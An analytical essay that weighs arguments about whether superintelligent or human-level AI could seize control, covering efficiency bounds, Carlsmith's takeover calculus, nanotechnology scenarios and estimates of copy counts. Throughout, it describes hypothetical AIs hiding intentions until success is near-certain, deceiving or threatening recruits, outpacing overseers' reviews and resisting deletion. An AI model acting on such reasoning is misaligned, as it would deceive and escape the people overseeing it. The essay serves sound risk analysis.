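# Does Superior Intelligence Guarantee Success? The Dispute over AI Takeover and How Far Human-Level Minds Could Get

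## The two questions and the ideas they depend on

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence, or a small group of people using one, gains control that the rest of humanity cannot reverse. Philosophers and computer scientists worry about it because it could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many accounts of how it might happen start from a machine far more intelligent than any person. People disagree about whether such intelligence would be enough to take control and whether a takeover would require it.

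Chess shows why being the better thinker may not be enough. A king and queen can force checkmate against a lone king in ten moves or fewer. A player who never errs, if left with the lone king, will hold out as long as possible but still lose to anyone who knows the standard technique. That player can draw only if the opponent blunders. Making the best available choice therefore doesn't guarantee a good result, which also depends on the position and on what the other side does.

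Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of disaster from advanced AI, grants the same point about tic-tac-toe in *Superintelligent* (2016). Against a person who plays correctly, a superintelligence can at best draw. But he adds that in a real game that it badly wanted to win, the machine might sabotage its opponent, because the real world allows many more moves than the nine squares do. Much of the dispute is about this addition. If the real world offers enough moves, almost no position is lost. If it does not, a program that runs on other people's computers, with no money and no legal standing, may start out closer to the position of the lone king.

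One question is whether cognitive superiority ensures that a system achieves its goals. The other is how much control human-level minds could seize if they had an AI's speed, ability to copy itself and means of acting on the world. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that the danger does not depend on superintelligence, because AIs with roughly human skills could come to outnumber people and command more resources, and could win if they coordinated.

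The two questions are related. An AI that plans at least as well as people do can expect to achieve its goals at least as well as it would by following the best plan people could devise for it. So if capable humans in the AI's position could seize control, a better planner in that position could too. If they could not, the case for takeover must depend on what the AI can think of that they cannot.

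### Intelligence, and what it needs in order to act

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good noted that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from dealing with people to making wise decisions and doing original science. He left open what it is made of and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

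Yudkowsky's definition covers tasks like tic-tac-toe, where no system can far exceed a competent human. His scale rates a system in each domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal, and a superintelligence is strongly superhuman or optimal in all of them. This report combines these definitions and uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, or performs optimally where no improvement is possible.

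This definition compares the machine with the best individuals, so a system could meet it and still face several billion people with their armies, courts and laboratories. Yudkowsky goes further and expects that even groups of people could not find systematic errors in its estimates. The definition also covers only skills, so a system could meet it without having any money.

Besides skill, the machine would need means of acting, which some writers call actuators. These are whatever turns decisions into effects, such as network access, money, hired people, robots or legal authority. It would not need a body. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could earn money through research and trading, recruit human allies by deception, threats or honest promises, have those allies rent property and servers, and operate robots or military equipment remotely. He admits that this is speculative, but it does show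 that a system could use some means of acting to gain others. This makes it hard to separate what a system starts with from what it could acquire before anyone objected.

Cognitive labour is the total amount of thinking that a set of minds can do, counting their number, speed and quality. This total doesn't always show which problems they can solve or how quickly. A thousand copies of a mind working for one day do as much thinking as one copy working for a thousand days, but only the thousand copies can have an answer by tomorrow, and only if the problem splits into parts. And if none of the copies can have a necessary idea, more thinking of the same quality may not make up for it.

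### How much advantage is enough

Takeover requires control that others cannot undo, not just influence or wealth. Karnofsky sets a similarly high bar for what he calls defeat, in which AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He explicitly excludes subtle manipulation. Takeover as defined here is a little broader, because it includes people who use AI to seize power and does not require violence.

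Bostrom calls the lead that would make this possible a decisive strategic advantage. According to a participant in Katja Grace's online reading group (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), his 2014 book *Superintelligence* explains it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, adds that what counts as such an advantage depends on the situation, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since a ruler may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

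One of Grace's readers suggested that the United States might have dominated the world had it used its first atomic bombs on Soviet cities and kept building more. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and losing several cities might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. Grace thought the American scenario plausible but pointed out that no small group inside the bomb project could easily have taken over the world. This point matters for AI too, because the people who build a decisive weapon do not automatically control it.

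One rough estimate in the same discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader found this too demanding, since control of a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered that even a 10,000-fold rise would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold rise it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. On these rough figures, a team that starts very small could gain an enormous advantage and still have less than everyone else combined. Christiano allowed for an exception, in which one resource suddenly becomes far more important and a company goes from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90%.

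Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers" describes the abilities that could close such a gap. *Superintelligence 8*, the next instalment of the reading group, gives six: intelligence amplification (improving its own mind), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. An AI could therefore be a superintelligence, better than the best human at all six, and have none of the superpowers. A system that had them would almost certainly succeed, so the disagreement is about how a superintelligence would gain them.

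The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review of the book *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objects to this step. Bostrom had pointed out that a small increase in brain size and complexity separates humans from other apes and brought them spectacular power. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Perhaps, he suggests, a supercomputer will compare to people more as an elephant compares to a mouse than as a man compares to a mouse. His reply shows that one favourable case is a thin basis for a general law, though it does not show that further intelligence would bring little power.

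### Four claims that writers run together

An argument that a superintelligent AI would take over usually contains four claims: that the AI finds better plans than people do, that some plan available to it would succeed, that it prefers this plan to its alternatives, and that nobody stops it. Examples that feel persuasive often combine several of these. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of a book on AI risk, compares a superintelligence with a parent, whose experience and planning ability give a massive advantage over a child. Young children lie to one parent about what the other has said without realising that parents can text each other. Parents do plan better, but they also have the phones, money, car keys and legal authority, so a parent without these would be a fairer test of planning alone.

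The essay *what if superintelligence is just weak* assumes even more. It describes a hypothetical future with a billion robots in which AI runs the military, the media, biolabs and critical infrastructure, and points out that disempowering humanity would not then take superintelligence. That seems right, but the scenario gives AI this power from the start, so it offers little evidence about whether intelligence could get AI into that position.

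The claim that AI finds better plans is the easiest of the four to measure. Researchers can give people and machines the same task with the same information, in games, forecasting, persuasion or research, and compare what they do. But a chess result measures only skill at chess, while a plan for seizing power draws on many abilities and may fail at the weakest of them. And in games like tic-tac-toe, where people already play close to optimally, even a far more intelligent player can't find much better moves.

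The claim that some available plan would succeed is harder to test, because nobody can run the experiment. The indirect evidence includes cases in which small groups took control of states, studies of whether more intelligent people gain more power, games in which the stronger player starts at a disadvantage, measurements of the steps that thinking cannot shorten, and thought experiments about capable humans in the AI's position. A single working plan is enough to make the claim true, so refuting particular scenarios does not settle the question, as there may be a plan that nobody has thought of. But a vivid scenario does not prove that its steps would work. Yudkowsky agrees that superintelligences are bounded, but he warns sceptics against the related mistake of treating "bounded" as "small", since the heat of a supernova is bounded too.

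The claim that nobody stops the AI overlaps with the claim that a plan would work, because a plan's success already depends on the defences it would meet. But the first claim also covers whether people change the situation beforehand, by noticing preparations, withholding access or declining to build the system. Other AIs may also resist. Matthew Barnett, in a comment on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, argues that an attempt at violent takeover would give everyone else a strong motive to fight back, including AIs whose goals it would hinder. Karnofsky expects less from such a balance of power, because if AIs share goals that differ from ours and are willing to coordinate, the outcome depends on their total number and resources against those of humans. He also expects warning signs but doubts that they would be enough, because in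 civil wars and revolutions people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly. Evidence about how fast governments and companies detect misconduct, and what they do once they have, is as relevant to this disagreement as evidence about the machines.

That leaves preference. Carlsmith separates being able to take over from choosing to, and compares an AI's favourite takeover plan with its "best benign alternative", the best thing it could do without taking over. He lists five factors: how satisfied the AI would be with that alternative, how much it values the world after a takeover, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how likely it thinks success is, and how much it dislikes failing. As rough arithmetic, let *B* be the value of the benign alternative to the AI, *S* the value of a successful takeover after subtracting the unpleasant means, and *F* the value of a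 failed attempt, with *S* greater than *B* and *B* greater than *F*. An attempt is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is higher than

(*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

With *B* at 60, *S* at 100 and *F* at 0, the AI needs a better than 60% chance of success before a takeover attempt is worthwhile. If *B* is 95, it needs better than 95%. If success is virtually certain, how bad failure would be hardly matters, and even a slight preference for the world after takeover is enough reason to try.

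Carlsmith thinks that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on this last case, in which an AI is so capable that it can take over easily and by many routes. That is why, in these arguments, an AI told to make a single paperclip might conquer the world just to double-check its work. Even a 1% chance of being shut down and losing the paperclip would make that plan much less attractive. Barnett argues that even an easy takeover may not be worth attempting, if trade and lawful accumulation of wealth would serve the AI better.

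### Ability and goals

So an AI's ability affects what it would choose but does not determine what it wants. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so a brilliant mind and a dull one could in principle have the same final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he allows minor exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal. He also argues that many different goals would give an agent reason to acquire resources and protect itself. This is the usual reason people expect AIs to seek power.

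The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes that catastrophe follows from that argument. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but that does not mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Supporting the fear of takeover would require showing that AIs are likely to pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, and he finds that the leading arguments do not show this. Evidence about whether AIs would pursue power to that degree comes from how training shapes a system's motives and from what trained systems choose when their goals conflict with people's. This evidence is mostly different from the evidence about what a system could achieve if it tried.

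Karnofsky starts with ability because few things could end civilization if they "tried", and he thinks building one would be cause for worry even before anyone had worked out its motives. The following sections also focus mainly on evidence about ability and take the AI's goals as given.

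## Conceptual argument: what planning better than humans guarantees

We may be able to say what a superintelligence would not miss, even though nobody can list everything it would think of. Yudkowsky calls a system efficient, relative to some group of people, if they cannot improve on its beliefs or its plans. If a superintelligence would be efficient in this sense, we can set a minimum for how well it would achieve its goals, even if we don't know how it thinks. That minimum is useful, but people can easily mistake it for a prediction that the machine would win.

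### Beliefs and plans that people cannot improve

*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on Arbital, a reference website to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, divides efficiency into an epistemic and an instrumental part. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. It can still be wrong about how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, for example, but you should not be able to tell in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high. If you had a good reason to expect that, the agent would already have used the same reason to lower its estimate.

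Share prices are the closest everyday example of epistemic efficiency. The market can badly misprice a large company, and the price may later crash. But someone who claims to reliably predict 10% moves over a month from public information is almost certainly mistaken, because other traders would already have acted on any method that worked. If an AI were epistemically efficient, the same suspicion would apply to a person who claims to know better than it does. This doesn't guarantee any particular level of accuracy, though, because in a chaotic system even the best possible forecast may soon be little better than a guess.

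The analogy is incomplete because thousands of competing traders, with money at stake, correct a market price, while a single AI would have to correct itself. In a comment under the Arbital entry, a reader tries to prove that it would. The reader assumes that a superintelligence never keeps a bias it knows about, and that it predicts its own remaining errors better than people do. If people could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could too, and it would already have corrected it. The second assumption comes close to stating the conclusion. That assumption holds if a superintelligence is defined as a system that beats people at every cognitive task, but a real AI could be superhuman at most things and still be poor at finding its own mistakes.

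Instrumental efficiency means that an agent's strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of for it. The stock example is a "paperclip maximizer", an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will follow plan X, but you can see a plan Y that should yield more paperclips. An efficient AI won't follow X unless Y has a flaw you missed or X is better than it looks. It won't necessarily follow Y either, since a third plan may beat both. This is a good reply to stories in which a brilliant machine overlooks something any viewer can see.

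For an ordinary chess player, modern programs already have this property. When the program makes a move that looks strange, the player should conclude that it is good. It took much longer for the same to hold for experts. According to Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, computers always won from 2006, but human advice could still improve their play until around 2016. The entry also allows for a system that astonishes masters but has odd weak spots and sometimes makes moves they can see are wrong.

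Outside such narrow domains, nobody has yet found an instrumentally efficient agent. Markets don't qualify, because they produce prices and do not choose plans. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars to get a market to design a nuclear reactor that no engineer could improve. The claim that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything therefore extrapolates from board games and prices to the whole world. This seems reasonable for a system far better than people at all cognitive tasks, but it is less secure for the AIs that would come before such a system.

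### A minimum for expected utility

Yudkowsky says outright that a superintelligence "is not omnipotent" and cannot bring about every outcome that someone can describe. His claim is an inequality. Let *U* be the agent's utility, a number for how much it values an outcome, and let E[*U* | *π*] be the average utility it can expect from plan *π*, weighting each outcome by its probability. Then

E[*U* | the agent's plan] ≥ max E[*U* | *π*],

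where the maximum runs over every plan *π* that people can think of and that the agent has the means to carry out.

Because of the condition about means, a plan that needs a laboratory doesn't count if the agent has no laboratory and no way to get one. The probabilities also have to be right, so a person who thinks of a bad plan and overrates it has not raised the minimum. *U* measures how satisfied the agent is, which may have little to do with how much it controls.

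The inequality does not give a probability of takeover, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the agent, the status quo 0.5 and a failed attempt 0. The best takeover plan that people can devise for it would succeed with probability 0.1, and the best possible one with probability 0.3. People can also think of leaving things alone, which is worth 0.5, more than either attempt. So the guaranteed minimum is 0.5, and the agent reaches it by doing nothing. It would attempt a takeover only if the chance of success were above 50%, so it poses no threat of takeover even though it may be able to find a plan three times as likely to work as any that people could devise.

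The result depends on how much the AI values the status quo. An AI that expects its developers to delete it or replace its goals may value the status quo very little.

| Value of the status quo | Minimum set by human plans | What an efficient agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Does not try |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Tries only if it finds a plan with a better than 20% chance, which people have not found |
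| 0.05 | 0.1 | Tries, with a chance of success between 10% and 30% |

At 0.2, efficiency doesn't settle the matter. An efficient agent sees every plan that people see, but the definition doesn't ensure that it finds the best possible plan. Arbital recommends picturing a paperclip maximizer as a time machine that always outputs whatever leads to the most paperclips. That describes an optimal agent, and someone who relies on it will overlook the difference between 0.1 and 0.3.

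The minimum for utility also gives a minimum for the chance of takeover only at 0.05, and it does so there because the example has so few outcomes. If people offered the AI a bargain worth 0.6, perhaps some resources of its own in return for cooperation, even an AI with a 55% chance of seizing control would do better to accept, provided it trusted the offer.

### When a person can describe the winning plan

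In September 2021 Yudkowsky applied the inequality in a written exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk. Yudkowsky argued that he could himself describe a strategy that used advanced nanotechnology to defeat humanity before anyone could react. He thought an AI could almost surely obtain that technology. Efficiency then implies that either people are wrong about how well the strategy would work, or the AI will do at least as well by its own goals, perhaps by a method nobody has imagined. He therefore treated his scenario as a plausible lower limit on how badly people should expect to lose.

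He also expected such an AI to hide its intentions while its chance of success rose from 90% to 99% and beyond, and to act once the drawbacks of waiting outweighed the benefits. Tallinn found no obvious flaw in this but said he would love to see someone challenge it.

The reasoning is valid, but efficiency justifies only its last step. It also assumes that the technology is physically possible, that the AI can develop it with the means it has, that nobody stops the work, and that the AI prefers the result to its alternatives. If any of these assumptions is false, Yudkowsky has not described a winning plan, and the guaranteed minimum drops to what the next-best human plan would achieve.

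This kind of nanotechnology goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Nanosystems* (1992) analysed machines that would build things by using mechanical force to move reactive molecules into exact positions, a process called mechanosynthesis. Chemists usually mix substances and let the molecules collide at random. In principle, Drexler's machines could also assemble copies of themselves.

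*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines attempts to develop this. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle began a project to build a "nanofactory" out of diamond-like material, which they hoped would be on the market by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all of the project's listed publications were theoretical or computational. One paper simulated two versions of a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. One version failed in four runs out of five and the other failed every time, though a later paper reported much better results from a more advanced simulation. The project's only experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty, gave up on diamond after ten months. The surface is so hard to image that the researchers could not have told whether they had placed anything on it.

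titotal guesses that at the current pace the technology is at least sixty years away, if it is possible at all. AI would speed up the research, but good simulations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and someone has to order parts, prepare samples and work out why experiments fail. On this view, an AI that chose this route would be slow and fairly easy to catch.

Readers objected, with some justification, that this misses Yudkowsky's point. The estimate covers only about ten years and assumes that AI does not rapidly improve itself, whereas his scenario involves a mind far more intelligent than ours. The post also describes AI as helping a physicist mostly with coding and grant applications, which is out of date. The delays in laboratory work are a better objection to his scenario, because they don't depend on how capable AI was in 2023.

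Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, is more favorable to the theory, finding that the mathematics holds up well enough to be interesting, even if real machines would be slower or weaker than Drexler calculated. Rintamaki wants to see the technology built, but counts only a handful of relevant experiments. In the most important, in 2003, researchers used a very fine probe to pick up and put down single silicon atoms on a surface kept at 78 kelvin, about −195 °C. Nobody has yet used mechanosynthesis to make a motor, let alone a machine that could build another one.

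The best-known critic was the chemist Richard Smalley, who argued that atoms would stick to whatever was moving them and that there wasn't enough room to control a reaction. Drexler answered that researchers had already placed single atoms, and that his method needed far fewer atoms at the reaction site than Smalley supposed. Rintamaki thinks that Drexler won. Drexler told the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in an interview that Smalley, the physicist Richard Jones and the Royal Society had all misunderstood his work. Even if he is right, rebutting the claim that something is impossible doesn't show how to build it.

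Other criticisms compare such machines with living cells. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* denies that nanotechnology could have any fundamental advantage over biology in energy efficiency. *Grey goo is unlikely* argues that a machine made largely of something rare would have trouble copying itself in the open, just as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the opposite lesson from biology. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), points out that algae are already microscopic, solar-powered factories that can copy themselves in less than a day. Evolution produced them in small steps, each of which had to be useful at the time, and it built mostly with proteins, whose folded shapes depend on weak forces. A designer who can plan ahead and choose stronger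 materials should be able to do better, and needs only one design that works, however many fail.

This is good evidence that remarkable small machines are possible, but weaker evidence that a new AI could make them soon. The supplement concedes that physical possibility does not settle what early smarter-than-human AIs could build. But it argues that the work seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that the testing phase need not be very long. Its main disagreement with titotal is over this claim. If the project needed fifty experiments in sequence, each taking a week, it would last about a year even if the AI thought instantly. Better thinking could reduce the fifty experiments to ten, or allow many to run at once. Nobody knows how much time this could save, because nobody knows which experiments the project needs.

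Doubt about feasibility also protects people less than it might seem to, because an AI could find out before it commits. With the earlier values of 1, 0.5 and 0, suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is within the AI's reach and that, if so, an attack would succeed 90% of the time. An AI that had to decide blindly would have an 18% chance of success and would not attack. If it could investigate secretly and without giving anything up, it would attack only if the technology worked, which would raise the overall chance of takeover from zero to 18%. But if investigating is likely to expose the AI, as titotal expects, much of that advantage disappears.

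Readers of titotal's post disagreed about whether the wider argument is weakened if nanotechnology is removed from it, and they used a ship as an analogy. Alice insists that the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are fine, she says it will sink anyway, on a sandbar. Some readers held that this should hurt her credibility at least a little, particularly if she had chosen the boilers as her clearest example. Others replied that the real prediction was sabotage by someone very resourceful, and that the boilers were only an illustration.

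Both have a point, but about different kinds of plans. The minimum in the inequality comes from plans that people can describe, so losing the best of them lowers it, possibly by a lot. The case for a resourceful saboteur rests on plans that people can't describe, and one failed example is only modest evidence against those. The supplement takes the second position, saying that humanity would lose even without any such technology and that the book's takeover story deliberately leaves it out. The plausibility of that story then depends on its own steps.

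### More moves than the rules allow

Confidence in plans that nobody can describe comes largely from Yudkowsky's point about tic-tac-toe, that players in a real contest can make moves its rules don't allow. LessWrong's *Logical game* makes the same distinction between "logical" chess, in which nothing exists except the board and the rules, and chess as people actually play it. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some of the extra moves in the real game, such as annoying the other player, bribing the referee and switching the pieces while nobody is looking.

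The Alignment Forum's *Rich domain* defines a domain as "rich" if people cannot search through all the best strategies and cannot easily prove that some outcome is out of reach. The real world is at the rich end of the scale, and logical tic-tac-toe is at the other. Both conditions concern what people can work out, so calling the world rich means that we can't put a firm upper limit on what a better planner might achieve, but it doesn't show that the planner could achieve any particular thing.

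The human side can use the extra moves too. A chess player who fears cheating can hire a guard, ask for cameras or go home. People who run an AI can disconnect it, and they control the environment it operates in. The tic-tac-toe example gives the machine more options but leaves out what the human could do with them. Still, the machine needs to find only one gap, while the defenders have to cover gaps they may not know about. Which side has the advantage depends on the setting, so the tic-tac-toe example can't settle the question.

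### Whether the danger starts at efficiency

Paul Christiano raised a different objection in the comments under the Arbital entry. He called this notion of superintelligence a sufficient condition for many interesting things but "not a necessary condition for almost anything". People mostly worry about systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and he saw no sharp change in safety or economic value at the point where a system becomes smarter in every way. The only thing that changes at that point is how hard it is for people to contribute anything useful. He even thought that assuming efficiency makes the safety problem easier.

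In his reply, Yudkowsky conceded that efficiency is a very powerful property and often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. He defended it as something to expect from enough raw cognitive power, and as a quick answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will do something foolish. Little is left to dispute here, since he writes in his own entry on superintelligence that most alignment problems should appear before a system gets that far.

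Christiano's point implies that an AI could take over without being efficient, if it is poor at many things but finds one plan that works. An inefficient AI could also overestimate its chances and try when it shouldn't. In the first example above, the status quo was worth 0.5 and the best human plan had a 10% chance of success, so an efficient agent would not attempt it. An AI that wrongly put that chance at 60% would make the attempt and fail nine times out of ten. Such failures might serve as warnings, but they could also do serious harm. An efficient agent wouldn't make this mistake, so the inequality is least useful for the systems that people will build first.

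### Companies as a test case

People sometimes say that companies are already superintelligences, although Bostrom's definition excludes them. If companies do count and the world has survived them, perhaps the fear of AI is overblown, or perhaps companies are the real danger.

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* describes companies as superintelligent only in a limited sense. They come closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, though he reserved that term for groups much more powerful than any that exist. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* explains the limit with two examples. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers because the work splits into parts. But if Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it would not have played much better than the best Go player among its employees. The entry suggests that strategy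 is more like Go than like designing aircraft, and companies often seem to make worse strategic decisions than their own chief executives would.

Companies are not efficient either. Share prices often jump when a company fires its chief executive or drops a policy that investors had known for years to be a mistake. Outsiders could see a better plan, but that didn't enable them to make the company follow it. Companies therefore fail the inequality's standard, which a superintelligence would meet.

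Christiano thought this was beside the point, because nobody who compares AI with a company claims that the company makes no visible mistakes. He considered an idealized company a better starting point for thinking about AI than an idealized human, and expected that many ways of giving AIs the right goals would also work for organisations. Companies also support his wider objection, since they hold a lot of power without being efficient.

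Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, tests the whole argument for existential risk by replacing "AI" with "corporation". In this version, companies pursue goals that don't match human welfare and have abilities that no single person has, so the future should be very bad. People see real problems with companies, but they don't generally expect them to end humanity. One can answer that companies consist of people, are not smart enough, or do not act as a single agent. Grace responds that the argument about AI then has to include those reasons and show that they don't apply to AI.

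Arbital lists several differences between an AI and a company. An AI could think much faster than a company's staff. It could run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, while a company's managers have their own careers and can go to prison. It could improve its own basic thinking processes. And a company's employees would presumably refuse to help exterminate everyone, including themselves. This last difference seems the hardest to dispute. Perfect cooperation between copies is a prediction about how AIs will behave, and speed matters less when work has to wait for physical processes. Companies are also constrained by rivals, governments and customers that are about as capable as they are. An AI surrounded by many capable AIs might face similar pressure, unless they sided with it.

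Grace's comparison with companies shows that being more capable than any individual and having different goals is not enough for catastrophe, so the argument for catastrophe needs more detail. But the comparison doesn't establish that AI would be as manageable as companies have been.

### What a takeover costs

The inequality takes the agent's preferences as given, and Grace doubts that most preferences would favour takeover. She writes that she would like some good romance, and that controlling the universe might help if it took no resources or effort. But it would take absurd amounts of both, so she doesn't consider it, and the same is true of almost any goal a person has. She also doubts that individual intelligence brings much power, but her objection about preferences would hold even if it did. The usual reply is that takeover would be easier for an AI. Grace accepts that it probably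 would be, but asks whether it would be easier by enough to make takeover the best plan available.

Even an AI that is certain a takeover would succeed may be better off not attempting one, because of the resources it would use up. Suppose that an AI values the status quo at 0.9 and a takeover that used up no resources at 1. If fighting, rebuilding and running everything afterwards would use up 0.15, the takeover is worth only 0.85, and the AI is better off leaving things alone however good its plans are. Grace imagines a superintelligent system that tries to increase Amazon's market share, broadly within the law. In this scenario, people buy so much from Amazon that they wonder if it is too much, but killing everyone is never the best way to increase sales.

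An agent's time horizon also matters. Someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the afternoon raising money for better chess training. Grace expects limited commercial demand for AIs with goals that stretch over centuries, because people rarely plan that far ahead. She also questions whether useful AIs need to be maximizers. A system could reliably push towards an outcome in familiar situations, as a good employee does, without taking every opportunity to bring it about. The inequality would then fail because the system doesn't look for the better plan, even though it might be intelligent enough to find it.

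These points apply to most goals, as Grace intends, but not to all of them. Someone who wants as many paperclips as possible, for as long as possible, never has enough, and Grace agrees that a true maximizer would want control over nearly everything. If companies run many AIs with varied goals, a few such maximizers could be enough to cause trouble unless the other AIs stop them. Takeover would also be easier for some AIs than for Grace, who would have to overcome everyone else with one body and one lifetime. An AI that could run a million copies of itself would have less difficulty, and the easier takeover becomes, the more goals it is worthwhile for.

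## Thought experiments: capable humans with an AI's speed, copies and means of acting

The ability to copy itself would help an AI even if each copy were no cleverer than a capable person. Several writers have therefore imagined people with an AI's speed, numbers and means of acting, and asked how much control they could seize. This is the human ceiling for takeover. If it is high, an AI could take over using only ideas that humans could have. Writers disagree about how high it is, partly because they give their imagined people different advantages.

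### How many copies one training run could pay for

Developers train an AI by adjusting it on huge amounts of data, which takes far more computing than running the finished system for a while. Karnofsky argues in his Cold Takes essay that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could therefore run an enormous number of copies of it afterwards. By "human-level" he means able to do more or less anything a person can do working remotely from a computer.

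He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and adjusts them for a human-level AI that arrives around 2036. Training takes 10³⁰ operations (single arithmetical steps), and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. Then

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time.

A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years, or 300 million copies running for a year each. They would outnumber Google's staff by more than 1,000 to one and the American armed forces, reserves included, by more than 100 to one. They would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky then expects their number to grow, as the copies earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer.

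Both inputs look different in 2026. Leading models take something like 10²⁶ operations to train, ten thousand times fewer than Karnofsky assumed. If the first human-level AI took that many, and a copy still needed 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same division would give only about 30,000 copies running for a year. Karnofsky noted that a date later than 2036 would make his numbers larger, which implies that an earlier date would make them smaller.

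The running cost may be wrong too. One reader of his essay checked the result another way, using the rule of thumb that a developer who spends as much on running a model as on training it can generate about as much text as the model learned from. If a model learned from 30 trillion tokens (pieces of words) and a person's thinking is equivalent to ten tokens a second, that text represents about 95,000 years of work, which is closer to 30,000 than to 300 million.

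But a company can also run a model on computers that weren't used to train it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects computing clusters around 2027 to be able to run millions of copies of a model, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Two million copies at 25 times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people.

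These estimates range from the workforce of a large company to that of a large country, and the argument is much stronger at the upper end. Karnofsky's conclusion that a hostile population as large as humanity would be a problem for civilization is hard to deny. At the lower end, the copies would first have to multiply a great deal, and somebody would have to supply the chips and electricity for that.

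### What each advantage adds

A mind that runs at ten times human speed has ten days to think about each day's events. Speed helps most when each step of thinking depends on the one before, because extra helpers can't speed up such work by sharing it. Speed also makes supervision harder. Anders Sandberg (2018) calls the growing differences in speed between computation and people's control of it "cybernetic gaps". An operator who reviews an AI's activity every morning has ten days' worth to read if the AI runs at ten times human speed, and almost three years' worth at a thousand times.

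Running in large numbers lets an AI trade in many markets or hold a million conversations at once. Being easy to copy is a separate advantage, because a copy already knows everything the original knew, while a company that wants a thousand more engineers has to find and train them. Losing one copy also matters little, and a single AI that gained access to enough computers could become many. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of a world with plenty of computing power but few AIs: "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". But copies share their blind spots, so a trick that fools one may fool all of them.

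AIs don't tire. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them, so a copy running nonstop works more than four times as many hours. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would match about 1.3 billion full-time workers, provided they had enough useful work to do. People who seek power also have to eat, sleep, look after their families and stay interested in that goal for decades.

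Coordination may matter most, and it is the hardest advantage to quantify. A hundred thousand people who agree on everything could do things that the same number of rivals could not. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would coordinate. One reader objected that his argument depends heavily on this assumption, and that most methods that would let AIs trust one another would also help their overseers. If AIs plot by email, an investigator can pose as an AI and ask about the plan. If they can inspect each other's inner workings, their owners can probably do so too.

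### Fast people with slow captors

Yudkowsky gives extreme speed to all of humanity in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim in a code, one star every second. After six weeks people have received about four million bits, which make up a single picture, and the next arrives ten years later. By then scientists have narrowed the possibilities to two main theories, and the second picture fits the theory that the pictures show a five-dimensional world.

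People eventually conclude that their universe is a simulation, and that the aliens running it are slow and not very bright. They hide their intelligence, talk the aliens into giving them internet access, and trick one of them into an errand that gives humanity advanced nanotechnology in the aliens' world. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity, so people think roughly 60 billion times as fast as the aliens. Yudkowsky also rules out help from machines by having the hardware melt whenever anyone in the story tries to build a powerful AI.

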